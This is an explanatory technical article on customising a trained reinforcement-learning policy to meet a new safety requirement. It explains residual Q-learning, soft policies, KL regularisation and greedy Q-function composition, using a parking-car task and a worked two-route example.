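# Adding a safety reward to an already trained reinforcement-learning policy

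## The problem: a trained policy and a new safety requirement

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to maximize the total reward. Adding a safety reward to a trained policy means changing the policy so that it meets a safety requirement that wasn't part of the original training and still does its original job.

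In *Residual Q-Learning*, for example, Li, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated car to stop in a given parking slot. It did so in 99% of attempts, but it also touched the slot boundaries in 42%, because its reward depended only on its distance from the target. The new requirement is easy to write as a second reward of minus 1 for every time step on which the car breaches a boundary. Changing the policy to meet it is harder, because the car must still park, and it could avoid every breach by never entering a slot.

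### States, actions and rewards

Such a task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (for the car, its position, speed and heading, along with the target), a set of actions (acceleration and steering), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish.

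The policy is trained to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards along an episode, with later rewards reduced by a discount γ between 0 and 1: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), γ = 0.99 makes a final reward of 1 worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which mildly encourages finishing early. For tasks of fixed length, γ can be set to 1.

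Most of what follows runs on the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then carrying on with the policy. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the values of the actions available one step later:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states. An algorithm can start from arbitrary values, apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and end up with the correct Q-function. The best policy then picks the highest-valued action in every state.

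### The new task

Suppose someone has trained a policy π for the reward r, or has copied it from demonstrations. Call π the prior policy and r the basic reward. The new requirement comes as an add-on reward r_R, such as the minus 1 per breach. Li and colleagues define the new task as the same MDP, with the same states, actions and physics, in which the reward is now

ω·r + r_R

where ω is a positive weight on the basic reward. The policy that solves this task is the customised policy. What separates the problem from ordinary reinforcement learning is that r may be unknown. One has the car, or the human driver's recordings, and no formula for what the driving was meant to achieve.

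If the safety reward is simply added to the basic reward, the policy that maximizes the sum will violate the safety requirement whenever doing so brings enough basic reward. The alternative is to set a hard limit on how often violations may occur. Choosing between a penalty weight and a limit is a separate topic.

### Soft policies

An ordinary optimal policy preserves little information about the reward it optimizes. Someone who wants to rule out the best action in a state needs to know whether the second-best action is nearly as good or disastrous, but the policy shows only which action is best.

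Soft reinforcement learning (also called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning) keeps it. At every step the policy earns a bonus of α times its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The temperature α sets how much randomness is worth. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, state the solution, which for a finite set of actions reads:

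V(s) = α · log Σ exp( Q(s, a)/α ), summed over the actions a

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ V(s′) ]

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/α )

The second line is the soft Bellman equation. Its Q is the soft Q-function, which counts later entropy bonuses as well as rewards. V is the soft value of a state, a smoothed maximum of Q over actions. The third line is usually shortened to "π is proportional to exp(Q/α)".

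Murphy derives the exponential in a short calculation. In a given state, the policy should maximise the average of Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s), subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives Q(s, a) − α(1 + log π(a|s)) − λ = 0, where λ is the multiplier that enforces the constraint. So log π(a|s) equals Q(s, a)/α plus a term that is the same for every action, and normalising the probabilities determines that term.

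The temperature α therefore determines how strongly the policy favors better actions. If one action has a value 2 higher than another, a policy at temperature 1 takes the better action about 7 times as often, and a policy at temperature 0.5 takes it about 55 times as often. As α goes to 0, the smoothed maximum becomes a true maximum, which gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

Haarnoja and colleagues argue that a soft policy is a better starting point for later specialisation because it tries to learn all the ways of doing a task instead of only the best one. This matters here because a policy that sometimes takes the second-best route already has an alternative if a new safety requirement forbids the best one. Li and colleagues also assume that their prior policy is soft when it comes from imitation, since human demonstrations are not perfectly optimal. Some of the methods depend heavily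 on this assumption about the demonstrator.

### Why not train again?

If one knows r and has a simulator that takes little compute to run, the obvious approach is to train a new policy on ω·r + r_R. Li and colleagues did this as a reference point for their own method, but it is often not possible.

The most obvious obstacle is that the reward r is unknown. One could try to infer it from the demonstrations, using inverse reinforcement learning, and then add r_R to the result. Li and colleagues advise against this because practical versions have to learn the reward and a policy jointly, which works worse than plain imitation in some environments.

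Retraining a policy for each new safety requirement also takes an impractical amount of work. Robot policies are now trained on large sets of demonstrations, while new requirements turn up one at a time on site. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that must open a drawer with a wine glass left beside it, when no demonstration contained the glass.

The policy has also learned behavior beyond the task. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example of smooth motion within the arm's mechanical limits, and another could be the humanlike driving of a policy trained to imitate a person. Few people could write a reward for such behavior, and training a policy from scratch on a hand-written reward would not encourage it.

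Training the old policy further with r_R alone can make it lose its skill at the original task. In the parking task, the car earns the maximum add-on reward by standing still. *PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the corresponding failure in robot arms. An update that enforces safety too abruptly pushes the policy into situations its training never covered. Its skill at the task then collapses, and without a task reward there is no signal to restore it.

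So the customised policy has to stay near the prior policy in some sense, and the common measure of nearness is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a customised policy π̂ and a prior policy π in a given state, it is

KL(π̂ ‖ π) = Σ π̂(a|s) · log( π̂(a|s)/π(a|s) ), summed over the actions a

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π̂ assigns more probability to actions that are rare under π. If π̂ ever takes an action to which π gives no probability, the divergence is infinite. Swapping the two policies generally changes the result, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Wu and colleagues look for the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the prior policy among all policies that keep within given safety limits. Their problem uses the prior policy in place of the basic reward.

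### What one has to work with

Which methods are open depends on how much of the prior policy's making has survived.

If the original reward r is available, the new task is ordinary reinforcement learning, and the prior policy is at most a head start. Having the old task's soft Q-function is nearly as good, because rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives r(s, a) as Q(s, a) minus the discounted average of V at the next state, and one can estimate that average from observed transitions. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts with an existing soft solution and examines how it can help solve a task with a different reward.

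More commonly, one has only the action probabilities. For a soft policy, Q(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s), so the logarithm of the probability gives the value of each action relative to the others in the same state, but not the overall level, V(s). Residual Q-learning, the method that Li and colleagues propose, does not need V(s). *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), which builds on the method, notes that it needs only the prior policy and r_R, so the prior policy can come from imitation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, likewise say that the problem matters most when r is unknown but a soft policy is available.

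Some policies do not even give the probabilities of their actions. Many recent robot policies are diffusion or flow models, which produce an action by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. Sampling an action from such a model is easy, but Wu and colleagues note that computing its probability can only be done approximately and takes considerable computation. Any method with log π in its formula therefore needs a substitute for that term. Bhattacharya and colleagues rely only on sampling.

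A model of the environment may be available alongside any of these. A program can use it to predict the next state, simulate sequences of actions before each move, and take the add-on reward into account when choosing, without further training the policy. Li and colleagues tested this on a highway simulator, using the simulator's own dynamics as the model, and *Residual-MPPI* (2024) does it for continuous control. In a survey, Murphy recommends this kind of planning when constraints keep changing, but warns that it makes each decision much slower.

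### Success rate and violation rate

Two numbers describe how a policy does on the combined task. The success rate is the share of episodes in which it completes the basic task. For the parking car, Li and colleagues count an episode as a success if the car comes within a set error of its target state inside 100 steps. The violation rate is the share of episodes with at least one breach of the added constraint. Li and colleagues report its complement, the non-violation rate. The violation rate doesn't depend on how long a breach lasts, but the add-on reward includes a penalty for every step of it. The parking policy's average add-on reward was −1.55 per episode. Since 42% of episodes had a breach, those episodes averaged between three and four steps in breach.

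A low violation rate means little on its own, because a policy can achieve it by doing nothing. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot-arm policies on 200 simulated household tasks, with an automatic monitor checking rules such as not toppling or spilling anything. Off-the-shelf policies broke no rule in 78 to 83% of runs, but they completed the task in fewer than 2%. In between half and four-fifths of the apparently safe runs, the arm never touched a relevant object. When it did touch something, it broke a rule 30 to 54% of the time.

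A policy's overall violation rate can rise even when its behavior has become safer. After further training on safe demonstrations, the rate for one policy, SmolVLA, rose from 16.8% to 37.3% because the policy acted far more often and so had more chances to do damage. Among the runs in which it touched anything relevant, the rate fell.

The success rate doesn't measure rule violations either. In the same experiments, 6 to 21% of each retrained policy's successful runs broke a rule on the way. Two policies with nearly equal success rates, 32.0% and 31.8%, had violation rates of 23.8% and 17.5%.

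Even with both the success rate and the violation rate, we can't tell how many successful runs included a violation. Peng and colleagues therefore sort every run into one of four outcomes (success or failure, with or without a violation) and put the share of safe successes first. Where a study gives only the two rates, that share is at least the success rate minus the violation rate, and at most the smaller of the success rate and the non-violation rate. For the parking car before customisation, the range is 56.7% to 57.6%, which is narrow enough. But for a policy that succeeds in half its runs and commits a violation in half, the share could be anything from zero to a half.

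### A two-route example

The differences between methods are easier to see in a task small enough to work out by hand. At the start, the agent chooses between action L, which leads to a short route, and action R, which leads to a long one. Neither action gives a reward. On the short route, the agent can take action a, which finishes the task but breaks the added rule, or action b, which stops without finishing. The long route has only one action, which finishes the task without breaking the rule. The discount, the weight ω and all temperatures are 1.

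| Path | Basic reward r | Add-on reward r_R | Sum | Finishes | Violation | Share under the prior policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, then a | 5 | −10 | −5 | yes | yes | 87.56% |
| L, then b | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | 0.59% |
| R | 3 | 0 | 3 | yes | no | 11.85% |

The last column comes from applying the soft formulas to the basic reward alone, working backwards from the end. The soft value of the short route is log(e⁵ + e⁰) = log(148.41 + 1), or about 5.007. The long route has only one action, so its soft value is 3. At the start, the odds of L against R are 149.41 to 20.09, so the policy takes L with probability 149.41/169.50 = 88.15%. After L, it chooses a with probability 148.41/149.41 = 99.33%.

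The prior policy has a success rate of 99.4% but a violation rate of 87.6%, although a route that follows the new rule earns only 2 units less basic reward. At a temperature of 0.5, the policy would take L even more often, 98.2% of the time.

These probabilities alone do not determine the rewards, because basic rewards of 6, 1 and 4 would produce exactly the same policy as 5, 0 and 3. The ambiguity is harmless in this case, since adding one unit to every path's reward does not change which path is best under the summed reward.

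The example also gives a sense of scale for the KL divergence from the prior policy. A policy that always took R would score perfectly on both rates and have a divergence of 2.13, while one that always took L and then a would break the rule every time and have a divergence of only 0.13.

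## Residual Q-learning: using the prior policy in place of its reward

Li and colleagues' residual Q-learning replaces the basic reward r with the relative action values implied by a soft policy's probabilities. If the prior policy is the soft optimum for r, then without using r the method finds the same policy as soft reinforcement learning on ω·r + r_R.

### The derivation

The derivation starts from the prior policy's soft formulas, rearranged as before:

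(1) Q(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s)

(2) r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[ V(s′) ]

Li and colleagues write the soft value V(s) as α log Z(s), where Z(s) is the sum of exp(Q(s, a)/α) over the actions. (An appendix to their paper prints line 2 with the sign reversed, but the main text has it the right way round.)

The combined task has its own soft Q-function, Q̂, at its own temperature, α̂:

(3) Q̂(s, a) = r_R(s, a) + ω·r(s, a) + γ · E[ α̂ log Σ exp( Q̂(s′, a′)/α̂ ) ]

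Now define the residual Q-function as Q_R = Q̂ − ω·Q. Subtract ω·Q from both sides of line 3 and replace r by the right-hand side of line 2. The term ω·Q then appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and drops out:

(4) Q_R(s, a) = r_R(s, a) − ωγ · E[ V(s′) ] + γ · E[ α̂ log Σ exp( Q̂(s′, a′)/α̂ ) ]

The unknown reward has gone, but the unknown V is still there, and so is Q̂. By the definition of Q_R and line 1,

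(5) Q̂(s′, a′) = Q_R(s′, a′) + ωα log π(a′|s′) + ω·V(s′)

The last term is the same for every action a′. Adding a constant to every Q-value in a state simply adds that constant to the smoothed maximum, so ω·V(s′) comes out of the logarithm and cancels the −ωγ · E[V(s′)] in line 4. With the prior weight ω′ = ωα, this leaves

(6) Q_R(s, a) = r_R(s, a) + γ · E[ α̂ log Σ exp( ( Q_R(s′, a′) + ω′ log π(a′|s′) )/α̂ ) ]

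The right-hand side contains only the add-on reward, the prior policy's probabilities and Q_R itself. An algorithm can therefore start from arbitrary values and apply line 6 repeatedly, as with any Bellman equation. The customised policy chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q̂/α̂). The same substitution removes V(s) there too, and gives

(7) π̂(a|s) ∝ exp( ( Q_R(s, a) + ω′ log π(a|s) )/α̂ )

When α̂ equals ω′, this is just the prior probability multiplied by exp(Q_R/α̂).

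Running the method requires only ω′, the product of ω and α, but interpreting the result requires knowing α itself. Someone who believes α is twice its true value, and sets ω′ accordingly, gives the basic reward twice the intended weight. Wang and colleagues note that the prior policy's temperature may not be available, and treat ω′ and α̂ as two settings to tune.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* proved part of this result earlier. It showed that, for two tasks at the same temperature, the new Q-function equals the old one plus a correction, which can be learned from the old policy and the difference between the two rewards. With ω = 1, that difference is r_R. With any other weight, it would still contain r, which is why Li and colleagues subtract ω·Q instead of Q.

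### What the residual Q-function measures

Q_R is how much the new requirement changes the weighted value of an action. It includes future penalties and the basic reward that the customised policy will later give up to avoid them.

The two-route example shows both parts. All weights and temperatures are 1. At the end of the short route Q_R is simply the add-on reward, −10 for action a and 0 for action b. The prior policy chooses a with probability 0.99331 and b with probability 0.00669, so one step earlier

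Q_R(L) = log( 0.99331 · e⁻¹⁰ + 0.00669 · e⁰ ) = −5

The long route has a single action with no penalty, so Q_R(R) = log(1 · e⁰) = 0.

The −5 comes from a loss of basic reward, not from a penalty of 5 on any path. Once on the short route, the customised policy will almost always choose b, which avoids the penalty of 10 but earns 5 less basic reward than a. Residual Q-learning calculates this loss without access to the basic rewards, using the fact that the prior policy takes a about 148 times as often as b.

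At the start, the weights are 0.8815 · e⁻⁵ = 0.0059 for L and 0.1185 for R, so the customised policy takes L 4.8% of the time. After taking L, it chooses a 0.67% of the time. The customised policy has a success rate of 95.3% and a violation rate of 0.03%, while the prior policy has a success rate of 99.4% and a violation rate of 87.6%.

Solving the full reward directly gives the same answer. The three paths have summed rewards of −5, 0 and 3. The soft value of the short route is log(e⁻⁵ + e⁰) = 0.0067, and the odds of L against R are 1.0067 to 20.09, so the probability of L is again 4.8%. The soft Q-value of L has fallen by 5, from 5.0067 to 0.0067.

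Most of the lost success comes from episodes in which the policy enters the short route and then stops. The temperature α̂ causes this. When α̂ is lowered to 0.5 and ω′ stays at 1, the policy takes L only 0.25% of the time and succeeds in 99.75% of episodes.

### Two training algorithms

For a real task, a neural network has to approximate Q_R. With a finite set of actions, Li and colleagues use residual soft Q-learning. The program stores transitions, each with a state, an action, the add-on reward and the next state. For each one it computes a target,

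y = r_R + γ · α̂ log Σ exp( ( Q_R(s′, a′) + ω′ log π(a′|s′) )/α̂ )

and adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between y and Q_R(s, a). The Q_R inside the target comes from an older copy of the network, which keeps the target from moving too fast. Ordinary soft Q-learning differs in only two places: it has the full reward where this has r_R, and it lacks the term ω′ log π. Li and colleagues made the change by replacing the target in an off-the-shelf deep Q-network.

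With continuous actions such as steering angles, the sum becomes an integral that a program can't compute exactly. Soft actor-critic, the usual alternative, trains a second network (the actor) to output a distribution over actions, while the critic estimates the Q-function. In residual soft actor-critic, the program samples the next action a′ from the actor, and the critic's target is

y = r_R + γ · [ Q_R(s′, a′) + ω′ log π(a′|s′) − α̂ log π̂(a′|s′) ]

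The actor is then trained to maximize the average of

Q_R(s, a) + ω′ log π(a|s) − α̂ log π̂(a|s)

over its own actions. The prior term ω′ log π has to appear in both formulas. If it were missing from the critic's target, Q_R would leave out the basic reward that later actions give up, which is the whole −5 in the example. Li and colleagues also describe a tree-search version, which plans at run time and needs no further training.

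Neither algorithm requires transitions to come from the current policy, so a team can take recordings from the old task, label each step with the new reward, and train on those.

For the parking car, Li and colleagues used a prior weight of 0.0097, so one time step in breach carries the same penalty as choosing an action whose log-probability under the prior policy is about 100 lower than the alternative's. They multiplied this weight by ten for the first 100,000 training steps so that the new policy began by copying the prior policy. This sped up early exploration and made training more stable.

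An implementation can be tested by setting the add-on reward to zero everywhere and α̂ equal to ω′. Q_R = 0 then solves line 6, so the customised policy should equal the prior policy. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports a test with zero add-on reward on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The actor started as a copy of the prior policy and stayed frozen for a million steps while the critic settled, but performance still collapsed once the actor could change.

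The paper's explanation is that soft actor-critic chooses an action by drawing a number from a bell curve and squashing it into the range from −1 to 1. This concentrates probability near the two limits, so the action with the highest log π can be far from the one the policy takes when it acts without randomness. Training that rewards log π may then push the robot's actions toward those limits. Line 7 is consistent with this because its formula concentrates the policy on the prior's highest-probability actions whenever α̂ falls below ω′.

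The remedy was to replace the prior's distribution with a narrow Gaussian centered on its usual action, which makes ω′ log π a penalty on the squared distance from that action. Training became much more stable. The drawback, which the paper doesn't discuss at length, is that the replacement keeps only the usual action and loses the information about the second-best route that a soft prior was supposed to preserve.

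The derivation also assumes that the old and new tasks have the same transitions. A common shortcut, treating each safety violation as the true end of the task, breaks that assumption and can make the policy fail at its original task. In the same paper, a simulated supervisor could trigger an emergency stop during a moon-landing task. When the critic treated each stop as the end of the task, the success rate collapsed even with an add-on reward of zero, because the policy learned to avoid stops at the expense of landing. The fix is to end the recording at the violation but keep the estimated value of the next state in the critic's target.

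### The reward that a prior policy implies

Li and colleagues assume that the prior policy is a soft optimum. Taken literally, this rules out very little, since any policy that gives every action some probability is the soft optimum for the reward α log π(a|s). *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* includes a short proof. Let some other policy π′ act under that reward at temperature α. In each state, its average reward plus entropy bonus is

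Σ π′(a|s) · ( α log π(a|s) − α log π′(a|s) ) = −α · KL( π′ ‖ π )

This is never positive, and it is zero when π′ = π. No policy can do better than π.

Many other rewards have the same optimum. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch identified all of them in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the set compactly. A reward is compatible with π when it has the form

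α log π(a|s) + f(s) − γ · E[ f(s′) ]

for some function f of the state. The true basic reward is in this set, with f equal to the soft value V. The f terms are an instance of reward shaping, a way of altering rewards without altering the best policy. Along an episode, what one step subtracts for the next state the following step adds back, so only f at the starting state survives, and no action can change that. Adding r_R to α log π therefore leads to the same customised policy as adding it to r.

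In the two-route example, the log-probabilities along the three paths add up to −0.13, −5.13 and −2.13. Each sum is the path's basic reward (5, 0 or 3) minus 5.13, the soft value of the start.

One could therefore skip residual Q-learning and give the reward r_R + ω′ log π to any soft reinforcement-learning algorithm. Li and colleagues show that the two approaches are equivalent in theory by adding ω′ log π to both sides of line 6. In practice, ordinary soft actor-critic with this reward never learned to park the car. They think the critic struggled because it had to learn the complicated function log π along with everything else, whereas the residual version has log π from the start and learns only the correction.

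Wang and colleagues nevertheless built their policy-gradient version on this form. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when good rewards follow. Residual policy gradient uses the reward r_R + ω′ log π − α̂ log π̂ at every step. When α̂ equals ω′, the last two terms amount to a penalty on the KL divergence from the prior policy.

The entropy bonus is easy to get wrong. On Half Cheetah, the group compared ways of adding it to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Counting the bonus once at every step gave an average return of 4,994, counting it only for the current action gave 3,292, and counting it twice for the current action gave −115. Results varied a lot between runs.

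### When the implied reward is wrong

Using α log π as a reward assumes that every action the prior policy takes often is desirable and every action it rarely takes is bad. This is correct by construction if the policy was trained to convergence with soft reinforcement learning. If the policy imitates people, the assumption may be wrong, and α log π may not be a reward that anyone would want to maximize.

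Small changes to the prior policy in the two-route example show how much can depend on this. The penalty stays at 10, and ω′ and α̂ stay at 1.

| Prior policy | Prior success rate | Customised policy takes L | Customised success rate | Customised violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft optimum | 99.4% | 4.8% | 95.3% | 0.03% |
| Chooses b ten times as often after L | 94.1% | 33.3% | 66.8% | 0.02% |
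| Takes R once in 10,000 episodes | 99.3% | 98.5% | 2.1% | 0.66% |

All three prior policies do the basic task well. In the second row, a slightly clumsy imitator stops short in about 6% of episodes. The method therefore treats stopping short as not very bad, and a third of the customised policy's episodes end that way. In the third row, the demonstrator knew about the long route but hardly ever took it. The method therefore treats the route as very bad and produces a policy that is safe but almost useless. Testing the prior policies on their own task would not have revealed either problem, because both come from actions those policies rarely take.

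The problem is worse in states that the prior policy rarely visits, and a new safety requirement tends to send the customised policy there. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method. The prior policy has to indicate good behavior in the situations that the *customised* policy meets, and imitation doesn't guarantee that it will. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the theoretical limit, which is that a policy determines its reward only up to shaping and up to arbitrary changes in states that the optimal policy reaches with probability zero. A soft policy has some small probability of reaching every reachable state, so in theory the second ambiguity disappears, but a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most of the states that are rarely reached.

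*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) proposes an implied reward of zero in states that no demonstration covers. The method clones a policy from demonstrations and uses α times the logarithm of its probability relative to a uniform policy as a reward, which differs from α log π only by a constant. Ideally, this reward is positive for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions in the same states, and zero for all actions in unfamiliar states. The policy would then have an incentive to return to demonstrated states whenever it leaves them.

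For this to happen, the cloned policy must become uniform where it has no data, but Watson and colleagues found that the usual neural networks typically extrapolate to the limits of the action range. Such a policy assigns high probability to an arbitrary extreme action, and residual Q-learning would use that probability as if it were strong evidence about the basic task. They instead use a network with a wide final layer of periodic functions, which makes the policy approximately uniform away from the data.

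More recent work suggests that the idea scales. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) used a reward of this kind to fine-tune pi-0.5, a large robot policy, and reached at least 90% success on five of six simulated manipulation tasks. They aimed to improve performance on the original task, with no added requirement, so the result is evidence for the implied reward but not for customisation. They also took the reward from the probabilities of a smaller policy, which had the special final layer and was cloned from demonstrations, rather than from pi-0.5 itself.

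Li and colleagues ran into this problem with a simulated humanoid robot, the only case where they had to use a prior policy trained by plain behavioral cloning. A method that used the prior only to restrain the new policy earned more total reward there than residual Q-learning did. They attribute this to the cloned policy's lack of diversity. They advise putting any part of the basic task that can be specified, such as avoiding collisions, into the add-on reward. This seems right, because log π is then needed only for the parts that nobody can specify.

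### How this differs from inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the demonstrator was roughly optimal, and tries to recover the reward explicitly. Residual Q-learning can skip that step because the shaping terms don't affect the resulting policy. They would affect it if the environment changed, because the reward α log π contains the expected soft value of the next state under the *old* transition probabilities. If the car is now carrying a heavy load, for example, those terms no longer cancel, and the implied reward mixes the demonstrator's goals with the dynamics of the lighter car.

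An explicit reward could in principle carry over to the new car, but recovering it accurately takes demonstrations from two different environments or with two different discount factors, as Watson and colleagues note, citing the identifiability result of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch. A team with one robot and one set of recordings rarely has such demonstrations.

Inverse methods have the advantage that they can use experience beyond the demonstrations to improve their estimate of the reward, but they are unstable. When Watson and colleagues started two such methods from a cloned policy, the policy quickly lost what it had copied, because it was trained to maximize a reward that began at random values. Residual Q-learning avoids this kind of forgetting because its reward is fixed from the first step, but for the same reason it can't correct any errors in that reward.

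### Corrections to the action instead of the value

Residual policy learning has a similar name but is a different method, in which the learned correction applies to the action itself. In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) start with a controller π(s) that outputs a single action and train a network f to add an adjustment, so the robot carries out π(s) + f(s). They treat the old controller as part of the environment, which lets any reinforcement-learning algorithm train f. The last layer of f starts at zero, so the robot initially behaves as before. The critic trains alone until its error falls below a threshold, because a poor critic would otherwise make a good controller worse.

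This method requires much less of the prior policy, which can be hand-written code and doesn't have to be optimal or provide action probabilities. That makes it attractive for large robot policies whose action probabilities are hard to compute. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile et al., 2025) freezes a cloned policy and trains a small correction that takes the cloned policy's action as an input. *EXIMO* (2026) does the same with a policy that acts on camera images and language instructions. However, Scherer and colleagues observe that published learning curves for such methods consistently show a severe drop in skill at the start of fine-tuning.

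For adding a safety requirement, the important difference is which reward each method needs. Silver and colleagues train the correction on the task reward, and the two later methods also need a signal of success. If r is unknown and r_R is the only reward available, these methods preserve the original skill only by limiting the size of the correction. Residual Q-learning preserves that skill to the extent that log π is a good substitute for r.

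The two methods also make different changes easy. A small steering correction can keep a car from clipping a line by a few centimeters, even if the prior policy never steered that way. Moving the car to another route could take large corrections over many steps. Residual Q-learning can switch routes by shifting probability from one to the other, as in the two-route example, but only if the prior policy already takes the safer route often enough.

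## Greedy combination: adding value functions learned separately

Residual Q-learning has to run again for every new prior policy because its training target includes log π. A shortcut is to learn a Q-function for the add-on reward alone and add it to the prior policy's log-probability only when the agent chooses an action. A team could then train one Q-function for staying off the lines and use it with every parking policy it has.

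Call this function Q_A. It satisfies the ordinary soft Bellman equation with r_R as the only reward:

Q_A(s, a) = r_R(s, a) + γ · E[ α̂ log Σ exp( Q_A(s′, a′)/α̂ ) ]

The greedy combination then chooses actions by

π_G(a|s) ∝ exp( ( Q_A(s, a) + ω′ log π(a|s) )/α̂ )

This is the formula for the customised policy with Q_A in place of the residual Q-function Q_R. As Li and colleagues point out, using it amounts to assuming that the best Q-function for the combined task is the sum of the best Q-functions for the two separate tasks.

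### Why the sum is too high

The basic Q-function gives the value of an action if the agent then does whatever is best for the basic task, and Q_A gives the action's value if the agent then does whatever is safest. When those later choices differ, the agent can make only one of them, but the sum of the two Q-values includes the benefits of both.

The two training targets show the size of the mistake. The target for Q_R has ω′ log π(a′|s′) inside the exponential, and the target for Q_A leaves it out. With a finite set of actions, a probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive and leaving it out can only raise the result. Q_A is therefore at least as large as Q_R everywhere. (With continuous actions, log π is the logarithm of a density, which can be positive, and this argument no longer works.)

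An overestimate does harm only when it differs between actions in a state, since the policy depends only on differences between action values. In the two-route example, it differs greatly. On the short route, the agent can always take action b and stop, which incurs no penalty. Q_A(L) is therefore 0 to four decimal places, the same as Q_A(R), and the greedy policy takes L 88% of the time, like the prior policy. Once on the short route, it avoids the penalty by stopping. It succeeds in 12.4% of episodes and breaks the rule in 0.6%. Residual Q-learning assigns L a value of −5 and succeeds in 95.3% of episodes.

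A larger penalty doesn't help. Even if the penalty for breaking the rule were 1,000, stopping would still incur no penalty, so Q_A(L) would still be 0. Lowering the temperature α̂ to 0.5 raised the success rate of residual Q-learning to 99.75%, but it reduces the greedy policy's to 1.8%, because the greedy policy then follows the prior's preference for L even more closely.

Li and colleagues tested a slightly different version, in which the add-on critic estimates the value of continuing with the current combined policy instead of the safest policy. In the example, this lowers the add-on value of L from 0 to only −0.03, and the success rate is 12.7%. The critic now includes the small chance that the agent will break the rule, but it still leaves out the basic reward that the agent loses by stopping. In the parking task, this version had a lower success rate and more violations than residual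 Q-learning.

### Q-decomposition

Summing value functions is a much older idea than deep reinforcement learning. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) traces it to work by Schneider and colleagues in 1999 and by Russell and Zimdars in 2003. In Russell and Zimdars's Q-decomposition, several learners each have their own reward and Q-function, and the agent takes the action whose Q-values have the highest sum.

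Whether adding separately learned Q-functions finds the best overall policy depends on how the learners update them. In Q-learning, each update assumes that the next action will be the best one for that learner's own reward, which gives the greedy combination and its overestimate. The Sarsa algorithm instead uses the action that the agent actually takes next. The Q-functions then all describe the same behavior, so their sum is the true value of that behavior, and repeated improvement can lead to the best policy for the total reward.

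In the two-route example, suppose the agent always stops after taking L. A Sarsa learner for the basic reward would find that L earns 0, not 5. R earns 3, so the agent would switch to R.

Someone who has only the prior policy can't make this repair, because relearning the basic Q-function under new behavior requires the basic reward. Residual Q-learning assumes that α log π can stand in for that reward, but using this substitute requires the training that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

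### Bounds on the error

The error should be small when the two policies mostly agree. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, made this precise for two soft policies, π₁ and π₂, each optimal for its own reward in the same environment. They average the two rewards instead of adding them, and average the Q-functions to match. At temperature 1, the true Q-function of the averaged task is at most this average, and at least the average minus a term C given by

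C(s, a) = γ · E[ D(s′) + max over a′ of C(s′, a′) ]

D(s′) = −2 log Σ √( π₁(a′|s′) · π₂(a′|s′) )

D is the Rényi divergence of order ½, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when the policies are identical and infinite when they have no action in common. C is the largest total divergence along any future path.

A second result bounds the regret, meaning the value lost by acting on the averaged Q-function instead of the true one. The bound sums C over the states and actions that the combined policy reaches, so disagreement between the two policies adds little to the bound in states that the combined policy rarely visits.

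In the two-route example with averaged rewards, the averaged Q-function gives L a value of 2.50. The true value is 0.08, and the bound guarantees only that it is above −2.35. The regret at the start is 0.67, while the guaranteed maximum is 3.55. Haarnoja and colleagues say that the bound is probably quite loose. I expect it to be least useful for safety requirements, because a requirement matters most in states where the task policy strongly prefers a forbidden action, and the divergence is large in those states.

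The bound also gives no guarantee for deterministic policies, whose divergence is infinite unless they are identical. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, have a bound that covers them. For two tasks in ordinary reinforcement learning, with Q-functions Q₁ and Q₂, the sum Q₁ + Q₂ is an upper limit on the true value. To get a lower limit, first define a gap:

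g(s, a) = γ · E[ max Q₁(s′, ·) + max Q₂(s′, ·) − max( Q₁(s′, ·) + Q₂(s′, ·) ) ]

The first two terms use the best next action for each objective separately, and the third uses a single next action for both. The summed value function overestimates the true value by at most the largest discounted total of g that any policy could collect.

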